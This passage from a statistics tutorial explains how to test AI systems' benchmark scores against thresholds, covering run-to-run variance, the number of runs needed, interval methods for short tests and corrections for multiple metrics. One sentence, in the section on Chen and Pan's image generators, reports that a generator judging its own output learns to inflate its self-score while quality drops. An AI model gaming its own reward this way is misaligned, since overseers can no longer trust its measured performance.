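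Ebika built two Cameroonian test sets, one in Pidgin and one in Camfranglais. Both have one item for each of the same 114 everyday situations, with the same correct labels, so Ebika does not count a result in one language as an independent replication of the other. A model trained on Pidgin scored 40.1% on Camfranglais when its training left out the test situations, and 63.7% when its training included them. The model that saw them also had more training items, so the overlap may not explain the whole gain.

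Data splits are related too. A researcher with one dataset can divide it into a training part and a test part many times, retrain each time, and average the scores. Eve and colleagues give the variance of the average over K random splits as

σ² / K + τ × (K − 1) / K,

where σ² is the variance of one split's score and τ is the covariance between the scores of two splits. The covariance arises because different splits reuse the same examples. As K grows, the first term vanishes and the second approaches τ, which only more data can reduce.

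A t-test on the K scores assumes that τ is zero. An older approximation by Nadeau and Bengio sets τ to σ² times the share of the data used for testing. With ten splits that each hold out 20% for testing, the variance of the average is then 0.28σ², while the t-test's estimate of it averages 0.08σ². If the scores are normally distributed, a system exactly at the threshold passes the nominal 5% test about 18% of the time. The approximation may be too pessimistic, because it implies that repeated splitting is worth at most about five times as much test data, and Eve and colleagues found gains of up to about eleven times after twenty splits. The false positive rate would be lower in such cases, but the researcher has no simple way to find τ from the split scores alone.

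### Testing by item and by run

An analysis over items has a weakness too, since it can miss something that changes a whole run at once. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of test in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*. They designed a protocol that makes a language model check each possible diagnosis against each piece of evidence, and tried it on 200 cases from Traditional Chinese Medicine. The models had two tasks, choosing the patient's syndrome and choosing the underlying disease process. For most models, they ran each task three times with the protocol and three times without.

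Their item-level test averages each case's score over the three runs and compares the 200 pairs of averages using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is based on the ranks of the differences. Their run-level test compares two sets of three overall scores using Welch's t-test (explained below). The p-values are two-sided.

| Model and task | Change in score with the protocol | p-value over 200 cases | p-value over runs |
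|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, syndrome | +0.080 | 0.0000035 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, disease process | +0.271 | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.067 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, syndrome | +0.267 | 6 × 10⁻²² | 0.013 |
| Qwen3-32B, syndrome | −0.087 | 0.00005 | 0.0009 |

The two tests give completely different results for Kimi K3. Without the protocol, its three runs on the same 200 cases ranged from 0.245 to 0.636, with a standard deviation of 0.218. The case-level test treats the average of these runs as fixed, and on that basis the protocol helps on many cases. But three new runs without the protocol could easily average more than the 0.576 that K3 reached with it.

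Liu and colleagues attribute the instability to K3's temperature, which its provider fixes at 1.0. That can't be the whole explanation if the model answers each case independently. The average of 200 independent scores between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most √(0.25 / 200), or 0.035, which is a sixth of what they observed. Something probably differed between whole runs, such as the software on the provider's servers. Liu and colleagues noticed one silent upgrade of a model's endpoint during their study and kept it out of their pooled results. Averaging out a change of this kind would require more runs, not more cases per run.

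A claim about both new cases and new runs needs support from both tests, or from a single model that includes both sources of variation. The gain in K3's score does not meet this standard, and Liu and colleagues claim only that the protocol made K3 more stable. They also warn that a run-level test with three runs on each side has little power, so p = 0.59 is weak evidence that the protocol made no difference to the score. The Qwen3-32B result, where the protocol lowered the score, is much more secure because both p-values are small.

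Repetition also changed one of their conclusions. In K3's first run, the protocol appeared to improve its score on the disease process by 158%. Over three runs, the score fell slightly with the protocol.

### When the threshold is another system's score

The hospital's requirement of 0.80 has no sampling error because it is a decision, but a published baseline does. Koa and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.0008 for their share-price forecaster. They calculated it as if the threshold, an error of 0.06737, were exact, although it is the score of another forecasting model, CALF.

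Whether the new forecaster is better than CALF also depends on how much CALF's error varies. If both systems have a standard deviation of s, and the researchers have n runs of one and m runs of the other, the standard error of the difference is

s × √(1/n + 1/m).

Koa and colleagues give no number of runs for CALF in their account of the test. The following figures are therefore only an illustration, calculated as if CALF varied as much as the new system (s = 0.00054) and its average error stayed at 0.06737.

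| Runs behind the baseline | Standard error of the difference | Size of t | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number | 0.00017 | 4.4 | 0.0008 |
| 10 | 0.00024 | 3.1 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.00036 | 2.1 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.00057 | 1.3 | 0.11 |

With one baseline run, the new system's lower squared error would no longer be statistically significant. More runs of the new system would not change this, because the standard error cannot fall below the 0.00054 that comes from the single baseline run. Even with unlimited runs of the new system, t would be 1.4 and the p-value about 0.08. The difference in the second metric, mean absolute error, would remain significant with one baseline run. It is over six times the standard deviation, and the p-value would be about 0.0001 under the same assumptions.

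These calculations assume that both systems have the same spread. *Welch's t-test* drops this assumption by using each system's own variance:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

Suppose the hospital's 0.80 was the average of five runs of its current program, with a variance of 0.00025, and the hospital wants to know whether the rival program is better. The rival averaged 0.826 over five runs, with a variance of 0.00073. The standard error of the difference is √(0.00073/5 + 0.00025/5) = 0.014, and t is 0.026 / 0.014 = 1.86.

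Welch's method also adjusts the degrees of freedom. Writing v₁ for s₁²/n₁ and v₂ for s₂²/n₂, they are approximately

(v₁ + v₂)² / (v₁²/(n₁ − 1) + v₂²/(n₂ − 1)).

Here the formula gives 6.5, and the one-tailed p-value is 0.055. The rival therefore narrowly fails against a measured threshold of 0.80, although it passed against an exact 0.80 with a p-value of 0.049.

The older two-sample t-test pools the two variances and would use eight degrees of freedom here, which makes little difference. Pooling matters more when one system varies far more than the other, because the test then uses runs of the steadier system to estimate the spread of the other. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores on the disease process had a standard deviation of 0.012 without the protocol and 0.129 with it. Liu and colleagues' Welch test uses about two degrees of freedom and gives p = 0.067, while the pooled test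 would use four and give about 0.02. Welch's test needs at least two runs of each system because spread can't be estimated from a single run, so the illustration with one CALF run had to use the other system's spread.

If researchers can run the baseline themselves, or get its answers to each question, they can do better than comparing two averages by comparing the systems question by question. Kübler and colleagues compared versions of a model with a one-sided form of McNemar's test, which uses only the questions on which the two systems disagree. They tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that stores some intermediate results in a less precise number format. Over 25,282 questions, its accuracy was 0.79 percentage points lower than the original's. It got 1,241 questions wrong that the original got right, and 1,042 right that the original got wrong. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement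 would be equally likely to favor either one, and the chance that 1,241 or more of the 2,283 would favor the original is about 0.00002. Treating the two accuracies as independent measurements would give a p-value of about 0.04 from the same data.

### Chance as a threshold

Chance is an exact number, but testing an average against it raises a different problem, which Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes pointed out in 2016 for brain-imaging studies. In these studies, researchers train a classifier on each person's brain activity, for example to tell which of two pictures the person is looking at. They then use a t-test to check whether the average accuracy across people is above 50%.

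A classifier's true accuracy is 50% if it finds no information and higher if it finds some. True accuracy is therefore never below 50%, although observed accuracy can be by chance. This means the average true accuracy across people is 50% only if every person's is exactly 50%. Rejecting the null hypothesis that the average is 50% shows only that some people's brain activity carries information, but readers usually take it to mean that the effect is typical.

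The same problem arises when researchers average over tasks, datasets or training seeds. Suppose a model answers four-choice questions in 16 subjects. It guesses in 12 of them, scoring 25%, and scores 45% in the other four. If each subject has enough questions to make these figures nearly exact, the average is 30%, t is 2.24 with 15 degrees of freedom, and the one-tailed p-value is 0.02. The average is above chance even though the model performs at chance in three-quarters of the subjects.

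Allefeld and colleagues proposed testing how common the effect is, such as whether more than half of the people show it. For the model above, reporting each subject's accuracy with its own exact binomial test would make the pattern obvious.

The objection depends on chance being the lowest possible true accuracy. That assumption is reasonable for a classifier tested on new data of the kind it trained on, but less safe for a language model answering multiple-choice questions, because the model can choose a plausible wrong option more often than random guessing would. If its true accuracy in some subjects is below 25%, those subjects lower the average, and the t-test against chance works like a test against any other threshold. The objection doesn't apply to a requirement such as 0.80, because true averages can lie on either side of that threshold.

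## How much can three, five or ten runs show?

Extra runs make a t-test easier to pass in two ways. The estimate of the standard deviation becomes more reliable, so the critical value falls, and the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. In the table, s is the standard deviation of the observed scores and σ is the true standard deviation, which the developers don't know. The figures assume a one-tailed test at the 5% level and normally distributed scores.

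| Runs | Critical value of t | Lead over the threshold that the average needs | Range that contains s 95% of the time | True excess that the test detects 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.92 | 1.69 s | 0.16σ to 1.92σ | 2.3σ |
| 5 | 2.13 | 0.95 s | 0.35σ to 1.67σ | 1.4σ |
| 10 | 1.83 | 0.58 s | 0.55σ to 1.45σ | 0.85σ |

With three runs, the average needs about three times the lead it needs with ten, because three scores give a very poor estimate of the spread. Their standard deviation comes out below half the true value 22% of the time, compared with 9% for five runs and 1% for ten. Three scores that lie close together are therefore weak evidence that a system is stable. If their standard deviation is 0.005, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.003 to 0.031.

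The critical value already allows for this uncertainty, so three runs produce no more false positives than ten if the scores are normal, but they do produce more false negatives. The hospital's first program had a standard deviation of about 0.016. If that were the true standard deviation and the program's true average were 0.83, well above the requirement of 0.80, the program would still fail a three-run test about a third of the time.

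### A verdict that hangs on one message

The rival program passed with scores of 0.81, 0.84, 0.79, 0.86 and 0.83, and a p-value of 0.049. If the last run had scored 0.82 instead, the average would have fallen from 0.826 to 0.824, the standard deviation would have stayed at 0.027, and t would have dropped from 2.15 to 1.99. The p-value would then have been 0.059, and the program would have failed. If each run covers 100 messages, the difference between passing and failing is one answer out of 500.

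Even if the program's true average and spread exactly matched those of the original five runs, a new set of five would pass only about 55% of the time.

A team that gets a p-value of 0.059 from five runs may want to run the program five more times and test all ten scores. If it would have stopped after a pass, this gives it two chances to pass, and a system exactly at the threshold then passes about 8% of the time instead of 5%. The team should fix the number of runs before it starts.

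With so few runs, the t-test also relies heavily on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. A *sign-flip test* assumes only that they are symmetric around their true average. If that average is exactly 0.80, a run scoring 0.04 above it is as likely as one scoring 0.04 below. The developers take each run's distance from 0.80 and try every combination of plus and minus signs. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as high as the observed one.

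The rival program's distances are 0.01, 0.04, −0.01, 0.06 and 0.03, which add up to 0.13. Of the 32 possible combinations of signs, three add up to at least 0.13: the one with all plus signs, and the two in which one of the 0.01s is negative. The p-value is 3/32, or 0.094, so the program fails this test.

The smallest p-value a sign-flip test can give is 1/2ⁿ, which is 0.125 for three runs, 0.063 for four and 0.031 for five. With fewer than five runs, the p-value can't fall below 0.05, however high the scores. With five, a system can pass only if every run is above the threshold, because a single run below it makes the p-value at least 2/32. A t-test can give a significant result after three runs only because it assumes the scores are normally distributed, and three scores are too few to check this.

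Neither test can detect a failure that does not occur in the data. With the training procedure that collapses one time in ten, three runs will include no collapse 73% of the time, and ten runs will include none 35% of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse.

### Choosing the number of runs

Developers can work out how many runs they need from the smallest excess worth detecting, Δ, and the power they want. Suppose first that they know σ. The test declares an excess when the observed average is more than 1.645 × σ/√n above the threshold. If the true average is Δ above the threshold, the observed average will be higher than Δ − 0.842 × σ/√n above it 80% of the time. The test therefore has 80% power when

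Δ − 0.842 × σ/√n ≥ 1.645 × σ/√n,

and solving for n gives

n ≥ ((1.645 + 0.842) × σ / Δ)² ≈ 6.2 × (σ / Δ)².

For 80% power to detect a true excess of 0.01 with σ = 0.016, the formula gives 16 runs. The t-test needs about 18 because it estimates σ from the scores. Halving the excess quadruples the number of runs. For 90% power, 1.282 replaces 0.842 in the formula.

The harder part is finding a value for σ. Colas and colleagues discussed this problem in 2018, when researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) often used five seeds or fewer. In one demonstration, they ran the same algorithm on a simulated running task with two different sets of five seeds, and a comparison of the two sets gave p = 0.031.

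One comparison of two real variants of an algorithm gave p = 0.1 with five seeds each. With that many seeds, the test would miss a true difference of the observed size an estimated 51% of the time, compared with 19% for ten seeds each. When the comparison was run with ten seeds each, the p-value was 0.0037.

They also showed how a small pilot study can mislead. In their example, researchers need 17 seeds per algorithm, but if five pilot runs underestimate the standard deviation by 40%, the calculation gives 7. Errors that large are quite common with five runs. They recommended 20 pilot runs. That is sound advice for small simulated robots, but it is more than many teams could now run in an entire evaluation. An option that needs fewer runs is to use the standard deviation that others have measured for similar systems, taking a value towards the high end.

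### Run counts for current agents

Bjarnason and colleagues made such measurements for coding agents, using twelve configurations that combined three models, two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and two temperature settings. The standard deviation over ten runs was between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. A test for normality found no significant departure from a normal distribution in eleven of the twelve configurations, although ten runs are enough to detect only a large departure.

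For comparing two agents with a two-tailed test, they give the formula

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.842) × σ / Δ)².

The factor of 2 appears because both agents' scores vary. At the median spread, detecting a two-point difference with 80% power takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. At the highest observed spread, detecting a one-point difference takes 51. A team that tests many metrics may need a stricter significance level. At the 1% level, detecting the two-point difference at the median spread takes 14 runs instead of 9.

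A one-tailed test of a single agent against an exact threshold needs fewer runs. For the same spread, a t-test needs about 6 runs to detect that the agent is two points above the threshold and 16 to detect that it is one point above. Bjarnason and colleagues also list some large differences for which one run per agent is enough, but only if σ is already known.

Other kinds of system vary much more. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, studied methods that automatically improve an agent by rewriting its prompts, stored notes or code without changing the model. They ran each of seven such methods, usually 8 times per model and benchmark, and evaluated each resulting agent 8 or 16 times. A method's score varies because each run produces a different agent and because the same agent scores differently from one evaluation to the next.

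They also collected 171 results from nine papers on such methods. The proposed method typically beat its strongest competitor by 3.4 points, and the middle half of the margins lay between 1.2 and 6.6 points. None of the results included an estimate of variance, and only six averaged more than one run of the method. The table shows how many runs of each method are needed to detect margins of these sizes with 80% power, using the same formula as above.

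| Benchmark | 1.2 points | 3.4 points | 6.6 points | 3.4 points, if each agent is evaluated many times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 33 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| OfficeQA (questions about US Treasury documents) | 75 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 152 | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 181 | 23 | 6 | 3 |

The smallest run counts are too low because the formula treats the spread as known. With two runs of each method, a t-test would detect the 6.6-point margin on SpreadsheetBench only about half the time. The larger counts are more trustworthy, but they are far above common practice. When Zeng and colleagues simulated a results table with one run per method, the best of four methods ranked first only 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench, where a random guess would be right 25% of the time, and between 51% and 73% of the time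 on the other three benchmarks.

### Why weak tests exaggerate

A test with low power misses many real improvements and exaggerates the ones it finds. The average of a few runs has to be far above the threshold to be significant. If the true excess is small, only unusually lucky sets of runs get that far, and developers report those as successes.

The next table works this out for a program whose true average is 0.81, with a requirement of 0.80 and σ = 0.016.

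| Runs | Chance that the test declares an excess | Average score in the experiments that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 0.819 |
| 5 | 32% | 0.817 |
| 10 | 57% | 0.813 |
| 18 | 82% | 0.811 |

With three runs, a passing experiment overstates the excess by almost a factor of two on average. Even when every experiment is run correctly, looking only at those that pass creates this bias. The average over all experiments, passing and failing, is still 0.81. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for developers, cites a 2020 paper by Card and colleagues for the same exaggeration in language-processing research.

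If the hospital plans a follow-up by taking the 0.819 from a successful three-run test as the true average, five or six runs will appear to be enough to confirm the result. The true excess is only 0.01, which requires 18 runs by the same formula. A follow-up with five or six runs is therefore quite likely to fail even though the program exceeds the requirement. Choosing the best of several runs causes a similar bias, but the exaggeration here occurs even if the developers report every run and average them all.

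### Few questions instead of few runs

A small number of test questions causes related problems. Expert-written questions are expensive, so many benchmarks are short. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, examined the usual method of calculating error bars for such scores from the observed standard deviation and the normal curve. The central limit theorem (CLT) is the mathematical basis for using that curve. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 pass/fail questions for models of known accuracy, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy.

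With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so even less often. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed answers thousands of times to estimate how much the average could vary, also contained it less than 95% of the time. The Wilson interval, an approximation designed for pass/fail data, came close to 95% even on the shortest tests, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally plausible.

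If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the observed standard deviation is zero, so the usual method gives an interval of zero width and the model appears to exceed any threshold below 100%. But the one-sided 95% lower bound is 86.1% with the exact Clopper–Pearson method, 86.7% with the Bayesian method and 88.1% with Wilson's.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson and Bayesian intervals to Clopper–Pearson, which they consider too wide. Their preference is reasonable for error bars, but less so for a claim about a threshold. Their simulations average over all possible accuracies, while a threshold test has to keep its false positive rate at or below 5% for a system exactly at the threshold. A model with a true accuracy of 0.88 answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly 7.8% of the time, and Wilson's lower bound is then above 0.88, which is a false positive. Clopper–Pearson keeps the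 false positive rate at or below 5%, but its intervals are wider as a result.

Arawjo (2026) ran broader simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, using tests with 15 to 100 items and covering pass/fail answers, ratings from 1 to 5 and scores between 0 and 1. Wilson's interval again did well for pass/fail scores. For comparing two systems on the same pass/fail questions, an older method by Bonett and Price was more reliable in the worst cases than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend. Bootstrap intervals were overconfident in almost all settings, and Arawjo advises against them for fewer than 100 items.

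Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. The cutoff is partly a judgement call, but one of Arawjo's examples shows that even 20 items can be too few. Eight prompts for a small model that sorts support tickets were each scored on 120 tickets. Arawjo then repeatedly drew 20 of these tickets at random to simulate a smaller test. The highest-scoring prompt in a draw was suboptimal 43% of the time. The software, which adjusts for the 28 comparisons between prompts, could rule out the worst prompt in only 3% of the draws. With 80 tickets, it did so 97% of the time.

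These findings are about questions, and neither paper tests methods for three to ten runs, but the warning about bootstrapping also applies to runs. Colas and colleagues found that bootstrapping with five seeds gave about twice the intended rate of false positives, and they recommended at least 20 seeds. The false positives are more frequent because resampling five scores underestimates their true spread. Bootstrapping also doesn't allow for uncertainty in that spread, whereas the t-test does so with a higher critical value.

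### What extra runs cost, and when a few are enough

The best argument for using only a few runs is that more runs take more computing time and money. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU hours on the 80 runs of the two models they hosted themselves, or about 44 hours per run. Detecting a difference of one point between two such agents would take about 3,200 GPU hours. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) studies models that revise their own harness, the software around the model, to play the games in the benchmark ARC-AGI-3. The paper reports that evaluating every version ten times instead of once would have added about $145,000 to the cost.

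In that study, extra evaluations would also have helped little, because the change in score varied widely across the 27 independent chains of revisions. With one evaluation of each version, the smallest average improvement the researchers could detect with 80% power was about 6.7 points. Unlimited evaluations would only have reduced this to about 5.9, and roughly eight more chains would have achieved the same. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, Zeng and colleagues found that repeated evaluation could cut the number of runs from 23 to 3, because most of the noise there came from the evaluation itself. A team with a limited budget should therefore find out whether more of the variation comes from the runs or the evaluations before paying for more of either.

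Ideally, a team would repeat the whole process for every run, including the search for good hyperparameters, but that usually takes far too much computation. Bouthillier and colleagues found that a team can search once and then vary as much as possible in each run, including the data split, the starting weights and the order of the examples. Varying more of these factors brought the estimate closer to the ideal one, with 51 times less computation.

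A weak result is still weak when runs are expensive, though. A team that can do only three runs can still report the average, the lower confidence bound and how large an excess three runs could have detected. For a coding agent with the median spread of 1.5 points, three runs can detect an excess of about 3.4 points, five runs about 2 points and ten runs about 1.3 points.

A few runs are enough when the margin is much larger than the spread. One run may be enough if earlier work gives a trustworthy value for σ. If a new coding agent's scores vary no more than those of the most variable agent that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, a single run needs to exceed an exact threshold by about 3 points to show that the agent's true average on those tasks is higher. A lead of 10 points would leave little doubt.

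Even a very large margin may come from a fault in the evaluation. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains reported for self-improving agents, many of them between 10 and 40 points. On SpreadsheetBench, the grading program that came with one method read every spreadsheet formula as an empty cell. Improving the agent raised the score of the model GPT-5.6 Luna from 35.3% to 73.7%, a gain that any statistical test would confirm. But adding one sentence to the original prompt, telling the model to write plain values instead of formulas, raised the original score to 75.2%. With the grader repaired, the original agent scored 69.4% and the improved one 75.3%. Across all the benchmarks with a flaw of this kind, repairing the evaluation cut the median gain from 17.6 points to 0.8.

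## When does testing many metrics and configurations need a correction?

Developers usually test more than one configuration or metric. Suppose the company that makes the hospital's first program writes five prompts and runs the program five times with each. The hospital has a threshold for each of four metrics: the share of urgent messages the program catches, the share of routine messages it clears, its accuracy on messages in Spanish, and the share of messages it sorts within two seconds. That makes a grid of 20 cells, and the company runs a one-tailed t-test at the 0.05 level in each. Whether 0.05 is the right level depends on what the company wants to claim.

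### How false positives add up

Suppose that every true average is exactly at its threshold, so no prompt exceeds any requirement. Each test then gives a false positive 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, all 20 correctly find nothing with probability 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, so the company gets at least one false positive 64% of the time. The probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests is the *family-wise error rate*, and the set is the *family*. For m independent tests at level α, the rate is

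1 − (1 − α)ᵐ.

| Tests at the 0.05 level | Expected number of false positives | Chance of at least one, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 20 | 1 | 64% |
| 100 | 5 | 99% |

The 20 tests in the grid are probably not independent, because the four metrics for one prompt come from the same five runs. A run that does well on Spanish messages may well catch more of the urgent ones too. Positive correlation usually lowers the chance of at least one false positive. If the four metrics always rose and fell together, the grid would amount to five independent tests, and the chance would be 23% instead of 64%. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, simulated five tests at the 0.05 level and got at least one false positive 22.7% of the time with independent metrics and 6.3%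 of the time with a correlation of 0.99.

Correlation doesn't change the expected number of false positives, which is still one for the grid. Positive correlation makes them cluster, so most grids have none and a few have many. A prompt that passes on all four metrics is therefore weaker evidence than it looks if the metrics move together. Other metrics are negatively correlated. For example, a run that flags more messages as urgent will catch more urgent ones and clear fewer routine ones. Negative correlation slightly raises the chance of at least one false positive, from 9.75% to at most 10% for two tests.

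### When one success is enough

If the company will announce a success whichever cell passes, it is making an *at-least-one claim*, which holds if any single test in the family succeeds. Any of the 20 tests could lead to a false announcement, so each one needs a stricter significance level. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the level by the number of tests.

The proof takes one line. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. With m tests at level α/m,

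P(at least one false positive) ≤ α/m + α/m + … + α/m = α.

The correction doesn't require independent tests. It also holds when some prompts really do exceed some thresholds, because fewer cells can then produce a false positive. Each test in the grid uses a level of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The family-wise error rate is then 4.9% if the tests are independent and lower if they are positively correlated, so the correction is stricter than necessary for correlated metrics. Other procedures, such as Holm's, are less conservative.

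The correction makes a test much harder to pass when there are few runs. With five runs, the critical value of t rises from 2.13 to 5.60. Given the spread of its five scores, the rival program would need an average of about 0.868 to pass, compared with 0.826 for a single test. A company should not divide the significance level unless its claim calls for it.

The FDA also ties the correction to the claim. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), its final guidance on trials that measure several outcomes, or endpoints, gives the example of a burn treatment that might speed up wound closure or reduce scarring, where either benefit alone would justify approval. Because the trial can succeed in two ways, the sponsor must control the overall error rate. At a one-sided level of 2.5% per endpoint, the FDA calculates that the chance of at least one false success grows to about 7% with three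 independent endpoints and 22% with ten.

### When every test must succeed

The hospital won't buy a program that meets only three of its four requirements. It needs an *all-or-none claim*, which holds only if every test in the family succeeds. For this claim, the company can test each metric at the 0.05 level without correction.

The argument comes from *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980; published in a statistics journal in 1982). Its example is upholstery fabric, which has to meet separate standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. Berger had found no quality-control textbook that covered such a case. The null hypothesis is that the fabric misses at least one standard, and the buyer rejects that hypothesis only if the fabric passes every test.

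Applied to one of the company's prompts, the proof goes like this. Suppose the program falls short on at least one metric, say accuracy on Spanish messages. The hospital can approve it wrongly only if it passes all four tests, including the one on Spanish messages. It passes that test at most 5% of the time, and it cannot pass all four more often than it passes one of them:

P(passes every test) ≤ P(passes the test on the failed metric) ≤ α.

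The 5% bound on the false positive rate holds regardless of the number of metrics or the correlation between them. Berger also proved that the bound is exact for one-tailed t-tests and binomial tests. The false positive rate approaches 5% when one true average is exactly at its threshold and all the others are far above theirs.

Statisticians call Berger's method an intersection-union test and call the method for "at least one" claims a union-intersection test. The names are easy to confuse, and in the blog exchange *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014), Berger corrected commenters who had credited him with the wrong test.

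The FDA applies the same reasoning to what it calls co-primary endpoints. Sponsors of a migraine drug, for example, may have to show that it relieves both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. The trial succeeds only if the drug does both, so the FDA asks for no correction. For the same reason, the trial of the eye-disease system could test sensitivity and specificity each at the full 2.5% level.

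Requiring every test to succeed reduces power. If the program truly exceeds all four thresholds and each test has a power of 0.8, four independent tests all succeed only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. With ten tests, it is 11%. Correlation between the tests reduces this loss. In simulations by Schultzberg and colleagues, five tests with a power of 0.8 all succeeded 33% of the time when independent and 77% of the time at a correlation of 0.99.

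To be sure of 80% power for the whole claim, the company can divide the false negative rate, instead of the significance level, by the number of tests. With four metrics, each test may then miss a true excess only 5% of the time, so each needs 95% power. The chance of missing an excess on at least one metric is at most the sum of these four chances, or 20%. In the earlier formula for the number of runs, 1.645 replaces 0.842, and the factor of 6.2 becomes 10.8. Detecting an excess of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.016 takes 28 runs instead of 16.

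### Can the tests be more lenient?

Because power falls so quickly when all tests must succeed, some researchers have proposed a more lenient level for each test, such as 0.06 or 0.07 instead of 0.05. The FDA calls these proposals unacceptable. Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”*, objected that requiring every test to pass at the full level can be far stricter than it appears. A drug with no effect on either of two independent endpoints passes both tests at the 2.5% level only 0.025 × 0.025 ≈ 0.06% of the time. Testing each at 15.8%, the square root of 2.5%, would raise that rate to 2.5% and increase power considerably.

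That calculation is right for a drug that does nothing. But a drug that relieves pain very well and has no effect on nausea would almost always pass the pain test and would pass the nausea test 15.8% of the time. The FDA's position is better for learning systems, because they often perform much better on one metric than on another. A company that tunes its prompt until the program catches nearly every urgent message may leave it exactly at the threshold for routine ones, which is close to Berger's worst case. Niehaus and colleagues accept that each test must keep its significance level if the aim is assurance about each endpoint separately.

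Some tests gain power without raising the error rate, but they are strange. Saikali and Berger (1998), in *More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem*, studied t-tests of several means against fixed standards. One of their tests for two independent means approves a product if both p-values are below 0.05, or both are between 0.05 and 0.10, and so on in bands of 0.05 up to 0.50. If one mean is exactly at its standard, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It then has at most a 5% chance of landing in the same band as the other p-value, so the false positive rate stays at or below 5%.

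This test would approve a program with p-values of 0.47 and 0.48 and reject one with 0.04 and 0.06. The rejected program would pass if its better score were slightly worse. Few buyers would accept such a rule. Saikali and Berger note that testing every mean at the full significance level has the most power among rules under which a better score never hurts. For a company with correlated or independent metrics, the practical way to get more power is to do more runs.

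Researchers can also combine the metrics into one, for example by counting a message as handled only if the program sorts it correctly and within two seconds. A single test then needs no correction. The FDA allows combined endpoints but warns that a drug can pass on the combination while worsening the most important outcome in it, so researchers should still examine each part.

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, used an all-or-none rule with two metrics. They trained image generators that score their own pictures during training. Left alone, such a generator learns to raise its own score while its pictures get worse, so an outside judge scores a small share of them. To show that this works about as well as having the judge score every picture, they trained every version with five seeds and measured how well the pictures matched their prompts on two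 benchmarks, GenEval and DPG-Bench. A version passes only if, on both benchmarks, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the fully judged version is no more than a fixed margin below zero.

For one generator, the margins were 5.55 points on GenEval and 2.25 on DPG-Bench. The full method, which used outside scores for a sixteenth of the pictures, beat the fully judged version by 4.2 and 2.3 points. It would have passed even with margins of zero, because the lower ends of the intervals were 2.20 and 1.47. A simpler version scored 1.6 and 0.7 points below the fully judged one but still passed because the margins allowed differences of that size.

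Chen and Pan were right not to use a stricter significance level for their two benchmarks, since a version must succeed on both. But they list five versions with sparse judging for this generator, and the 95% intervals in their rule are not adjusted for that number. This doesn't affect a claim about the full method, which is the one they propose. A reader looking for any version that passed would need a rule that also adjusts for the number of versions.

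### Some configuration passes every metric

The company is probably claiming that one of its prompts meets all four of the hospital's requirements. This combines an all-or-none claim about the metrics with an at-least-one claim about the prompts. The company should take the largest p-value for each prompt and compare it with 0.05 divided by the number of prompts, here 0.05/5 = 0.01. The table gives invented p-values for the grid.

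| Prompt | Urgent messages caught | Routine messages cleared | Accuracy in Spanish | Sorted in time | Largest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.030 | 0.210 | 0.004 | 0.060 | 0.210 |
| B | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| C | 0.0008 | 0.350 | 0.020 | 0.120 | 0.350 |
| D | 0.041 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.041 |
| E | 0.450 | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.260 | 0.450 |

Prompt B passes, because its largest p-value is 0.008. Prompt D fails, although all four of its p-values are below 0.05.

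The rule follows from the two proofs above. If a prompt misses at least one requirement, then by Berger's argument all four of its p-values are at or below 0.01 at most 1% of the time. Across the five prompts, these probabilities add up to at most 5%.

If the company had chosen prompt D beforehand and tested only that prompt, D would have passed at the 0.05 level with the same data. The company needs the stricter level because it would have announced a success if any of the other four prompts had passed. At the 0.05 level, the false positive rate could reach 23%, which happens when the prompts' results are independent and every prompt is exactly at one threshold and far above the other three.

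Dividing by all 20 tests would be too strict, because the level would be 0.0025 and prompt B would fail on two metrics. With five runs, the critical value of t is 3.75 at the 0.01 level and 5.60 at the 0.0025 level, so a company that corrects for the metrics as well as the prompts will miss many good prompts.

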